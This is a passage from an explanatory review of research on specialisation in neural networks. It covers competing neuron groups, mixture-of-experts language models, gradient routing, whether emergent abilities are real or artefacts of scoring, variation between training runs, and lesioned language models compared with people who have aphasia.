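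### Competition for inputs

Specialisation can also begin when parts of a network compete to handle each input. *Adaptive mixtures of local experts* (Jacobs, Jordan, Nowlan and Hinton, 1991) describes a system in which several small networks, called experts, share a task, and a gating network sets how much each one contributes. An expert that does slightly better on some inputs receives more of them, learns more from them and improves further.

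Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, created this contest without a separate gating network. They divided a layer of an image classifier into groups of neurons and used the strength of each group's activity to choose between them. The strength E is the square root of the sum of the squared activations in the group, and the routing probability is:

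probability of group k = exp(E of group k / T) / sum of exp(E / T) over all groups

The temperature T controls how sharply the rule favours the strongest group. With T at 1 and strengths of 3, 2, 1 and 1, the probabilities are 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The network then keeps the strongest group and sets the others to zero, so the classification error changes only that group's weights in the layer.

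Left to itself, this contest can collapse. A group that responds slightly more strongly gets more images, learns more and eventually takes them all. Rossigneux and Haroun therefore added a routing loss based on entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

routing loss = average entropy for single images − entropy of the average probabilities

With four groups, entropy ranges from 0, when one group has all the probability, to ln 4, or 1.39. If every image goes to the same group, both terms are 0 and so is the loss. If every image is spread evenly over all four groups, both terms are 1.39 and the loss is also 0. The loss reaches its minimum of −1.39 only if each image is assigned to one group with probability 1 and each group gets a quarter of the images. The routing loss doesn't use the images' labels, so the network has to find its own way of dividing the images.

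It divided the images partly by meaning. Images of related classes, such as different breeds of dog, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The mutual information between an image's class and its group was 0.649, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network, where the researchers took the most active group as the image's group.

Rossigneux and Haroun then removed each group and measured the loss of accuracy on the classes that mostly used it and on all other classes. They compared an ordinary network with a "clustered" one, which they had trained to concentrate its weights within the groups.

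| Network | Layer | Loss on the group's own classes (points) | Loss on other classes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups | Second | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Clustered weights | Second | 37.4 | 15.5 |
| Ordinary | Second | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Competing groups | Third | 27.3 | 9.2 |
| Clustered weights | Third | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Ordinary | Third | 19.9 | 13.1 |

Competition clearly made the damage more selective in the third layer. In the second layer, the gap between the two losses was 11.0 points with competition and 10.6 without it, despite the large difference in mutual information. The test partly creates such a gap, because it assigns each class to the group that responds most strongly to that class, and removing the most active group is likely to do the most harm. The clustered network had an even larger gap in the second layer, but its classes were divided very unequally among its groups.

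In another control, all groups stayed active during training while the routing loss still applied. The groups again came to favour different classes, but each worked poorly when used alone. To get groups that could work alone, the researchers had to make each one do so during training.

### Separate wiring without separate function

One might expect two parts of a network to divide the work if there are few connections between them. Béna and Goodman tested this with a task that seems ideal. Their network had two recurrent modules of 25 neurons each, and each module received an image of one handwritten digit. The network had to output one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd, both were even or one was odd and the other even. Each module could do its share by recognising its own digit and sending the other module a single bit indicating whether that digit was odd or even.

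All neurons within a module were connected, but only a proportion p of the possible connections between modules existed. For this layout, Newman's measure of clustered wiring becomes:

Q = (1 − p) / (2 × (1 + p))

With p at 0.1, about 62 connections run in each direction and Q is 0.41, not far below the maximum of 0.5. By the usual standard, this is a very modular network. Yet the modules were only weakly specialised, and each carried considerable information about the other's digit. Specialisation rose sharply only when Q was close to its maximum. A module needs only one bit from its neighbour, but training does not penalise it for receiving more.

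Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways, and all three showed the same trend. They trained a probe on each module, trained a readout on both modules and then ablated one, and checked how each module's activity varied with each digit. These methods measure what information a module contains, not what it uses, so the modules' contributions to the task could be more separate than the results suggest.

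These networks also provide a small controlled test of the idea about separate blocks of data. Specialisation fell when Béna and Goodman made the two digits equal more often, because each digit then carried more information about the other. Specialisation was stronger when each module received letters from a different set. These results support the general idea, but these networks started with modules, whereas a language model would have to form its own groups of neurons.

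Scarce resources also affected whether modules specialised. When both modules saw both digits, module size had the most influence, and the modules specialised once a single one was too small to recognise both digits. When each module saw only one digit, the number of connections between them had the most influence. In some networks, each module had its own output, and the more confident output was used as the answer. One module then often determined every answer and had to identify both digits, while the other supplied it with information. This is arguably also a division of labour, but the three measures do not detect it.

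A module's specialisation could change while the network processed a single example. With many connections between them, the modules became less specialised as soon as they began to communicate. If only one digit had appeared, both modules began to specialise in that digit. The same ablation might therefore suggest separate functions at one moment but not a few steps later.

### Experts in language models

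Many large language models now have competing parts built in, though their designers don't decide what each part will do. A mixture-of-experts model replaces a feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each such layer has 128 experts. The router selects eight, and the layer produces a weighted sum of their outputs.

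Researchers disagree about whether experts correspond to topics that people would recognise. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites early studies of multilingual models in which some experts mainly served particular languages, and later work in which the router's choices matched human topics only weakly. It argues that a "standing committee" of experts serves every domain. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that experts do specialise, but in narrow tasks rather than broad domains.

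Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, argue that much of the disagreement comes from counting how often the router selects each expert on text about a given topic. This count doesn't measure how much each expert contributes. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.3 and expert B a weight of 0.4, and before weighting, A's output would raise some feature by 5 and B's by 0.5. A then adds 1.5 to the feature and B adds only 0.2, although B has the larger weight.

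Zhuo and colleagues measured each expert's contribution with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a learned set of about a million. Because the layer's output is a weighted sum of the experts' outputs, they could calculate exactly how much each expert added to each feature. In layer 30, the expert with the largest router weight had 23% of the total weight on average, but the largest contributor to an active feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions. They counted an expert as "dominating" a feature if its average share was at least 20%, and 62% of the features had exactly one such expert.

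They then had GPT-5.5 describe a sample of the features that each expert dominated. One expert's features were mostly about Java and Android programming, another's about web page code, and a third's about geography and weather. Geometry had different experts from arithmetic and polynomials. So the experts match human topics to some extent, but more often narrow topics like Java than broad ones like computer code. This may be why studies that used a handful of broad categories found so little specialisation.

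This doesn't rule out a standing committee. The ten experts that dominated the most features in a layer made up 8% of the layer's experts but accounted for up to 30% of all cases of dominance. An expert also contains many neurons, which might serve different domains, so *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) looks for specialised neurons within and across experts. Only an ablation could show whether the model needs its Java expert to write Java.

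### Confining knowledge to chosen weights

Designers can also decide in advance where a network will store something. Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing for this purpose in 2024. As Rossigneux and Haroun explain, it applies masks to the gradients, and the choice of mask depends on the training data. Suppose a company wants to be able to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses. It reserves some weights, and whenever the training text is about such viruses, it multiplies the gradients for all other weights by zero. If an ordinary weight and a reserved one both have a gradient of −0.4 and the learning rate is 0.1, the ordinary weight doesn't change and the reserved one rises by 0.04. Both still contribute to the prediction. After training, the company sets the reserved weights to zero.

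Some of the loss will be unwanted. Text about viruses also teaches general biology and ordinary English, and some of that knowledge will end up in the reserved weights. Other text passes through those weights too, so the rest of the network may come to depend on them. A passing mention of a virus in an unlabelled news article can also leave dangerous knowledge in the ordinary weights.

The experiment with competing groups gives a rough idea of how large the unwanted loss can be when parts specialise without such masks. Removing a group from the second layer reduced accuracy on the other classes by about half as much as on the group's own classes. In the third layer, the reduction was about a third as much. Masking should cause less unwanted loss than this to be worth using. The most informative comparison is with a network of the same size that never saw the unwanted text, because it shows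 how much general ability must be lost along with the knowledge.

### Whether ability requires modules

Three experiments suggest that networks do not need modules to perform well. Although the networks in Rossigneux and Haroun's main comparison were organised very differently, the ordinary one classified 58.8% of images correctly, the one with competing groups 57.8% and the clustered one 57.7%. Similarly, Saha and colleagues' softplus and tanh networks both exceeded 95% on every task. In Béna and Goodman's experiment, accuracy even rose as connections between the modules increased and specialisation fell, although the extra connections also gave the network more adjustable weights.

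Dividing a network into too many groups can reduce its accuracy. When Rossigneux and Haroun used a trained router with 16 groups instead of four, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 51.0%. With their own rule, it fell by only about one point. Forcing the choice of group in the first of the three layers also reduced accuracy, and they suggest that this early layer computes features that many classes need.

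One advantage of modules is that other computations might reuse them. Shi and colleagues tested this by passing the output of the subnetwork for addition to the one for multiplication, so that together they computed a(a + b) without further training. With stronger penalties, the combination matched or outperformed the full network on that rule. Subnetworks from a network trained without a penalty could also be recombined, but they were larger and more diffuse.

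These were small networks with simple tasks, and scarce resources may make modules more important in other cases, as they did for Béna and Goodman's smallest modules. Even there, a larger network could have managed without being divided. A network can therefore score highly on two abilities without having a separate part for each, so failing to find such parts through ablation is no reason to doubt the scores.

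## Abilities that appear suddenly or by chance

Dobs and colleagues describe the separate systems for faces and objects in their networks as emergent, because nobody designed them. Researchers also use the word for two kinds of jump in scores, one where larger models have an ability that smaller models lack, and one where a single network goes from near chance to good within a short stretch of training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, covers both jumps with size and spontaneous internal organisation, but a network can acquire an ability suddenly without dividing into specialised parts, or divide into them gradually.

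### Jumps with model size

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One of their examples was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until they reached 68 billion.

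Another example was Word in Context, a test of word meaning. Given one worked example, the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing, and its developers suspected that its design or training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, which has a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later beat chance. But the size at which an ability appears isn't fixed. A PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where LaMDA, with 137 billion, and GPT-3, with 175 billion, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in design may explain this.

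Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then p²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | All 20 steps right (%) | Average number of wrong steps |
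|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.004 | 8 |
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 36 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 82 | 0.2 |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily as accuracy per step rises. The score for complete answers hardly changes as per-step accuracy goes from 0.60 to 0.80, then rises sharply. On a test of 1,000 problems, a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.60 would almost certainly score zero, although it gets most steps right. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that errors in real answers aren't independent, but they found that the approximation matched the pattern of the published results.

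They tested the explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens of each answer needed correcting, instead of by how many answers were perfect, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also generated more test problems and found that even the smallest models scored above chance.

Multiple-choice scores can produce a jump in a different way. If there are two options and the probability a model gives the right one rises from 0.45 to 0.55, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score changes more gradually. For two options, it is the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, so here it falls only from 0.30 to 0.20. When Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to tasks where LaMDA's performance had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared.

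Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring might hide gradual progress. On six tasks with apparent jumps, they found that the loss improved among small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought scoring was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, which have no intermediate steps to credit. The Brier result removes that objection for the LaMDA tasks, but not for every task.

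A jump in perfect answers still matters to somebody who needs correct sums, because a smaller model that gets 1% of them right is useless, while a larger one that gets 82% right may be useful. But the 1% score is poor evidence that the smaller model cannot add, since it may carry out four in five steps correctly.

### Which jumps survive smoother measures

Some jumps remain when the scoring is continuous. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability of the right answer and the Brier score all began to improve only after the model's loss on its training text fell below a threshold. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the length of the words a small model produced,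 changed suddenly at the same point.

Nobody has a good count of how many jumps remain when performance is measured differently. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two measures, multiple-choice accuracy and exact matching of the answer, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. That figure describes only which measures the claims relied on, so it doesn't show that the remaining 8% are the cases that are still emergent, as later researchers have taken them to be. A jump in multiple-choice accuracy may also appear in the Brier score, as it did on MMLU, and a jump among the remaining 8% may disappear under another measure.

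A jump that survives may also reflect an ability other than the one the test is named for. To do well on MMLU, a model needs to know the subjects and answer in the required format. If it learns the format suddenly, the probability it gives to the right option can jump even if its knowledge has grown gradually. Answering in the required format is the kind of extra demand that Hu and Frank measured.

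If an ability appears once a model's loss falls below a threshold, that threshold can explain sudden gains both during training and with increasing model size. Suppose that an ability appears suddenly after 50,000 steps in a large model and would appear after 200,000 in a small one. If developers stop training both models at 143,000 steps and compare them, only the large model will have the ability, and they will see a sudden gain with size. The small model might have acquired the ability too with longer training.

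### Why learning can speed up suddenly

Gradient descent makes small changes to the weights, but these can still produce a sudden improvement. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed this in 2013 with deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. Such a network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but it learns in a more complicated way because each layer multiplies the output of the one before.

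Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the starting weights, the training data split into independent features, each of which links a pattern in the inputs to a pattern in the outputs. A feature's strength, s, is larger if the feature accounts for more of the data. In a network with two layers of weights, learning one feature amounts to adjusting two weights, u and v, until their product a equals s. With a loss of ½(s − uv)², gradient descent changes u at the rate v(s − a) and v at the rate u(s − a). If the two weights start out equal, a grows at the rate 2a(s − a), and the solution is:

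a(t) = s / (1 + (s/a₀ − 1) × e^(−2st))

Here a₀ is the starting value of a, and t is training time, the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. At first a is close to zero, so it grows very slowly even though the error is large. Growth is fastest when a is half of s and slows again as the error vanishes. If a₀ is 0.001, two features with strengths of 2 and 1 develop like this:

| Training time | Feature of strength 2 learned (%) | Feature of strength 1 learned (%) |
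|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 60 | 5 |
| 3 | 99 | 29 |
| 4 | 100 | 75 |
| 5 | 100 | 96 |

Each column forms an S-shaped curve when plotted against time. The weaker feature stays near the bottom until about time 2, climbs steeply until about time 4.5, and then flattens out. The stronger feature rises earlier and faster. If the weaker feature started from a value 100 times smaller, it would rise 2.3 units of time later but just as fast, so the rise would look more abrupt after the longer flat period.

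With a single layer there is no plateau, because a grows at the rate s − a, which is highest at the start. The delay occurs because the two weights are multiplied, so while either is tiny, improving the other has almost no effect. Since a is continuous, the S shape does not come from a scoring rule. Real language models are not linear and their abilities do not divide neatly into features, so the formula can't predict when a language model will learn to add. It does show that an ability can improve suddenly without a sudden change in the learning rule.

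Induction heads, which help transformers repeat patterns from earlier in a text, involve a similar dependence between layers. Suppose that the word pieces, or tokens, "atten" and "tion" have appeared in sequence, and "atten" now appears again. A head in an earlier layer has marked each token with the one before it, so the earlier "tion" is marked with "atten". A head in a later layer uses that mark to find "tion" and copies it as the prediction. This kind of copying is possible only once both heads have developed, because the second relies on the marks made by the first.

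Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, describes the main evidence, which comes from Olsson and colleagues' 2022 study of 34 transformers. Every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, just as induction heads formed. The study measured each model's ability to use context by how much lower its loss was late in a passage than near the start. This difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the passage as near the start. The measure is continuous, so the jump is not an effect of all-or-nothing scoring.

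Chen and colleagues found a comparable change in BERT. Within a short period of training, particular attention heads began to follow grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object, and the loss dropped steeply. Scores on grammar tests improved afterwards. When the researchers discouraged this kind of attention during training, the model's grammatical abilities did not develop properly, so the heads contributed to those abilities.

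### Two clusters of runs

Some training runs never acquire an ability that other runs of the same design do, although the formula for linear networks implies that any run will learn every feature if training lasts long enough. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that this variation between runs explains many jumps in ability as models get larger, because researchers usually train only one model at each size.

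In one study, researchers trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one for runs that had learned a method that worked on longer numbers and one for runs that had not, with few scores in between. A researcher who used one run per size could find a sudden jump or a smooth trend, depending on the seeds.

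The invented figures below show how a gradual change can look abrupt. A successful run scores 80% and a failed one scores 0.

| Model size | Successful runs (%) | Mean score (%) | Most common score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 36 | 0 |
| 3 | 55 | 44 | 80 |
| 4 | 70 | 56 | 80 |

The proportion of successful runs and the mean score rise steadily with size, but the most common score jumps from 0 to 80% between sizes 2 and 3. Zhao and colleagues found this pattern in their addition networks, along with one change that was abrupt. No run could handle the longer numbers with fewer than three layers or fewer than two attention heads per layer. Once networks reached this minimum, a few runs succeeded, but most succeeded only at larger sizes. A typical run may therefore succeed only at a size well above the one at which the ability first becomes possible.

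In a related task, counting from one number to another, average accuracy first fell and then rose as the networks became wider, because the chance that a run would succeed did the same. Accuracy among the successful runs rose throughout.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, averaged over the test problems. This measure is continuous, and a large error on one token still shows when the other tokens are easy. The runs still formed two clusters.

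Training large language models hundreds of times would be far too expensive, so researchers imitated separate training runs with Qwen2.5, a family of already trained models. They gave the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When 5% of the mixture was MMLU questions, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero. At 10%, they split into a cluster near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently reached that level at 10%.

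The clusters at 10% also appeared in the loss on MMLU, where a single-peaked distribution would look this uneven less than one time in 1,000. The loss on the training text had only one peak, so runs with nearly the same overall quality can differ sharply in a particular ability. But the models in the lower MMLU cluster failed to answer in the required format, so this experiment shows chance variation in following the format more clearly than in knowledge. All 80 versions also shared most of their starting weights, and fully independent runs might vary more.

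In a third experiment, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted two rules. One rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other, the correct one for English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the first rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the second gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" On sentences like this, most six-layer networks scored about 100%, but some scored about 0%. Those at 0% had generalised differently from the same evidence and consistently applied the wrong rule, so their score doesn't mean they learned nothing about questions. The three-layer networks mostly scored around 70%, because they applied neither rule consistently.

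### Random jumps and attention patterns

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause of such differences in the PolyPythias networks, which have ten seeds at each of five sizes. They used four simple tasks: copying a sequence, repeating the end of a word seen earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and choosing the right name in a sentence about two people. A run counted as having the ability if its most probable next token was correct at the last checkpoint. They then searched the earlier checkpoints for when this first happened.

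The copying prompt was a series of numbers from 1 to 9, followed by the same series up to 8. All ten runs with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million got it right by the end of training, but some runs of smaller models never did. Runs of the same size could acquire the ability at very different times, though larger models acquired it earlier on average. Choosing the right name was harder, and most runs about the size of GPT-2 Small failed. Within a run, the probability of the right token could stay very low and then rise sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

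Baherwani and colleagues patched between checkpoints to test whether attention was responsible for the improvement. They recorded each head's attention pattern just after the ability appeared and imposed it on the same head in a checkpoint from just before. The information the head carried still came from the earlier checkpoint. Patching 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier network could already do much of the task if its attention went to the right places. In the copying task, one of the important heads attended to the previous token and another to the token to be copied, and the network needed both.

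The test somewhat favours the hypothesis, because the researchers measured the improvement on the same prompt they had used to choose the 16 most helpful heads. A new prompt would be a better test. In runs with 410 million parameters, the sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for random sets, so the heads are only partly specific to a prompt. The timing also varied between prompts, so an ability that appears suddenly on one prompt may appear more gradually on a test with hundreds of questions.

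In artificial tasks, the researchers knew which attention pattern was correct. One task presented 16 random bits and asked for 16 more. Each new bit depended on three of the first 16 and was 1 if an odd number of those three were 1. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16, and attending to only two of the right ones gives a network no useful signal, because the third can always reverse the answer.

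The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped in steps, each occurring when the network learned which input bits determined one output. Different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. When Baherwani and colleagues nudged every attention head towards the correct positions, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost immediately, so the hard part was finding where to attend. Patterns were hardest to learn when each output depended on about half of the inputs, and longer inputs also made the search harder. In a second task, each answer depended on only three neighbouring cells of a row. Networks learned this quickly from short rows but made no progress in 10,000 steps when the row had 512 cells.

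More attention heads sped up learning, and the researchers suggest that each head searches for a pattern independently. If so, a larger model succeeds earlier and more often partly because it makes more attempts at once. Extra layers did not help with the bit task and often made it harder. The evidence covers only elementary abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters. Sparse attention may be less of an obstacle for abilities such as recalling facts.

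Some features of a trained model vary little with the random seed. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that four training runs of one small model had very similar large-scale structure. Runs with the same broad organisation can still differ in whether a particular pair of attention heads has formed.

### Opposite deficits without damage

Suppose that two abilities each appear in half of the runs of some design, independently of each other. A quarter of the runs will then have both abilities, a quarter neither, a quarter only the first and a quarter only the second. Among ten runs, the chance that at least one has only the first and at least one has only the second is 89%.

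These two runs would form a double dissociation, which neuropsychologists have taken as evidence of separate parts. But nobody has damaged either network, and both had the same design and training data. The pair shows that something can vary separately, such as two attention patterns. The abilities may still share a part that forms in every run, such as an attention head that attends to the previous token. Comparing the networks wouldn't reveal this part, because they would all have it.

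This example is an illustration. Zhao and colleagues trained different networks for different tasks, and Baherwani and colleagues report the results for each ability separately, so neither study shows how often two abilities appeared in the same run. Independence is also only one possibility. If each ability still appears in half of the runs, the extremes are:

| Relation between the abilities | Both (%) | Only the first (%) | Only the second (%) | Neither (%) |
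|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Both depend on one pattern that forms by chance | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| They compete, and there is room for only one | 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Abilities could realistically compete in small models, which may not have the capacity for everything they could learn from the training text. Competition would make opposite deficits twice as common as they would be if the abilities were independent.

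Researchers could find out whether two abilities are linked by testing every run of one design for both and counting how many runs have both, neither, only the first or only the second. The tests should contain many prompts and use a continuous score, and the model should be of a size at which each ability appears in about half of the runs. Ten runs per size are too few, because even if the two abilities were independent and each appeared in exactly five runs, they would appear together in at least four runs about 10% of the time. Researchers would need about 50 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate link, such as 35% of runs with both abilities, 35% with neither and 15% with each one alone.

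The largest language models are too expensive to train 50 times, so their developers can't easily check whether a weakness is due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation when a large model lacks an ability that much smaller models acquire in every run, as the PolyPythias networks with 160 million parameters or more did with copying. It is more plausible when models as large as the one being tested have only just begun to show the ability.

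## Damaged language models and people with aphasia

The obvious human comparison for a damaged language model is a person with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage that occurs in about a third of acute strokes. Clinicians distinguish several types. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly, in fragments with broken grammar. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but what they say is often irrelevant or incoherent. Anomic aphasia mainly affects finding words, and conduction aphasia mainly affects repeating what someone else has said.

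In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 study by Wilson and colleagues in denying that the classical types of aphasia are natural kinds, or real divisions between patients. They warn that one label can cover very different impairments. They also checked 306 transcripts from AphasiaBank, a database of speech by people with aphasia and healthy controls, against a rule for the classical types. Only 50 fitted, although a short transcript may not contain every symptom of a type.

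Before inferring from a damaged model's errors that it is organised like a patient's brain, we first need to decide what counts as making the same errors. Suppose a patient tries to name ten pictures, gets six right, distorts the sounds of three words and gives no answer to the last. One damaged model might produce the same mix of errors on different pictures. Another might fail on the same four pictures but give no answer to any of them. A third might produce one broken sentence that a clinician would label Broca's aphasia. Each model matches a patient by one standard but may fail the other two.

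Researchers built the reading networks of the 1990s to model a particular disorder. Nobody trained today's language models to imitate patients, so a close match between damaged models and people with aphasia would be more surprising and would need an explanation.

### Matching a type of aphasia

The broadest standard requires only that a damaged model's speech resemble one type of aphasia. In 2025, Wang and colleagues set selected weights to zero and assigned each damaged model to the group of patients whose transcripts were most like its answer. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this method produced the intended kind of speech in only 2 of 42 attempts. Human experts judged that it mostly produced "model scrambles", such as endless loops and stray brackets, which no patient would say.

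The researchers therefore trained a classifier to distinguish healthy speech, three groups of aphasia and model scrambles. They ablated each attention head alone and ranked the heads by the probability the classifier then assigned to the target class. They then ablated heads together, in that order, until the probability exceeded 0.5, and restored any that were not needed. This reached the target in 38 of the same 42 attempts. They used the classifier both to guide the search and to score the result, but experts agreed with its labels on 90% of the answers.

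The search succeeded in 54 of 66 cases, which covered 11 models, two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets (any aphasia, Broca's and Wernicke's). With 101 heads ablated, one Llama model could no longer tell the Cinderella story in whole sentences, though it still responded that it knew the story.

However, when the models with Broca or Wernicke ablations answered prompts that the search had not used, only one of their 184 scorable answers showed the intended type of aphasia. A patient's diagnosis describes how the patient speaks in general, whereas each of these labels described a single answer. The ablations did impair the models on other tasks, as the ablated models got a median of 4 out of 15 short questions right, compared with 8.5 for the intact models. The ablations for the two types also shared a median of 54% of the heads in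 the smaller set, so they don't show that grammar and meaning depend on separate parts of the model.

Steering worked better than ablation. The researchers measured each model's average activity as it read transcripts by patients and by healthy speakers, subtracted the healthy average from the patient average, and added the difference to the intact model's residual stream while it answered. On new prompts, the classifier found the intended type in 67 of 153 steered answers, compared with 1 of 139 from the ablated versions of the same models. Experts could also tell the types apart. At least one of two experts applied the label "Broca-like" to 44 of 76 answers steered towards Broca's aphasia, compared with 13 of 77 steered towards Wernicke's.

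This is the strongest evidence that models contain something corresponding to the types of aphasia. But the directions came from patients' speech, so the models may only represent what such speech is like. An actor can imitate Broca's aphasia without losing any ability, and steering may make a model do something similar. Researchers still have to remove components to find out whether the model itself depends on separate parts.

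### Matching the mix of symptoms

Roll and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, covering many symptoms at once. They studied five models of about 1 billion parameters, from three families. In each ablation, they chose one layer and set a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the weights in one of its matrices to zero. They did this for four attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices. The 2,528 ablations produced 112,426 scored outputs in response to 20 prompts, such as describing a happy childhood memory or repeating the word "catastrophe". Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms. It also scored 6,000 responses from AphasiaBank, 1,000 from each of five aphasia groups and 1,000 from controls. The comparison with people used only 19 of the symptoms, because text records pauses poorly.

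Every symptom occurred in some of the damaged models' outputs. Unclear meaning, stock phrases and wandering off the topic were relatively more common after feed-forward damage. Roll and colleagues describe attention damage as relatively worse for sound and fluency, although false starts, a fluency symptom, were more common after feed-forward damage. The difference between the two mixes of symptoms was reliable but small, about as large as the effect of one step in severity. A classifier given the symptom rates from one ablation identified the kind of damage only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Replacing the weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, but that average was so close to zero that the two interventions were almost the same.

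The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Problems with meaning and grammar were most common after damage to early layers, whereas problems with sound and fluency peaked about 60% of the way through the network. Damage beyond about the 70% point had almost no effect. Roll and colleagues speculate that later layers, being closer to the output, handle the details of putting a message into words. These findings may not hold for larger models. At 7 billion parameters, ablations in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, and the contrast between attention and feed-forward damage reappeared only when the researchers damaged several layers at once.

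The overall mix of symptoms was very different from that of patients. The table shows how often the average symptom of each kind appeared in longer passages of speech or text.

| Kind of symptom | People with aphasia (%) | Damaged models (%) | Intact models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Sound | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
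| Repetition, stock phrases, off topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

From such differences, Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and are not what any damaged language system would produce. But the last two columns are almost identical. On average, most of the damaged models' "symptoms" were already present in the intact models. One example is repetition, which is common when a model always chooses its most probable next token. Many of the ablations were also too mild or too late in the network to have much effect. The comparison is therefore largely between patients and models that were working normally. A fairer comparison would use only ablations that clearly changed a model's speech, and would subtract the symptoms the model had before ablation.

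In a smaller set of texts, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to appear together in people, but only three pairs did in models. This difference is partly due to the low rates in the table, since rare symptoms have few chances to coincide. The patterns of co-occurrence in people and models had a correlation of 0.37, but this fell to 0.04 when the models chose their words with some randomness.

### From a model's errors to a patient's brain

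In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* (February 2026), a South Carolina group (Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues) compared models with patients' brain scans and reached a more favourable conclusion. They first fitted a regression to estimate the damage in each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of different errors a patient makes, using 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. Even in the best-predicted region, errors accounted for only 26% of the variation in damage.

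They then damaged LLaVA, a vision-language model with 13 billion parameters, by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. Each weight w became w × (1 + ε), where ε is a random number that averages zero. They entered each damaged version's error proportions into the regression to predict a brain lesion. They compared this prediction with the average lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar to the model's, and with the average lesions of five patients chosen at random. The prediction matched the similar patients' lesions better for 67% of the damaged versions in picture naming and 68% in sentence completion. The average gain in correlation was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

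Errors could pass this test without coming from a language model. The regression had learned from the same patients which lesions go with which errors, so its prediction should resemble the lesions of people who make those errors. An invented set of error proportions would probably pass too if it resembled some patients'. Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for one of their results, in which errors of meaning pointed to a lower pathway in the brain and errors of sound to an upper one. They write that the regression may have produced that pattern, and they leave open whether the model has a similar internal organisation. Two of them have stakes in companies that hold patents on the method.

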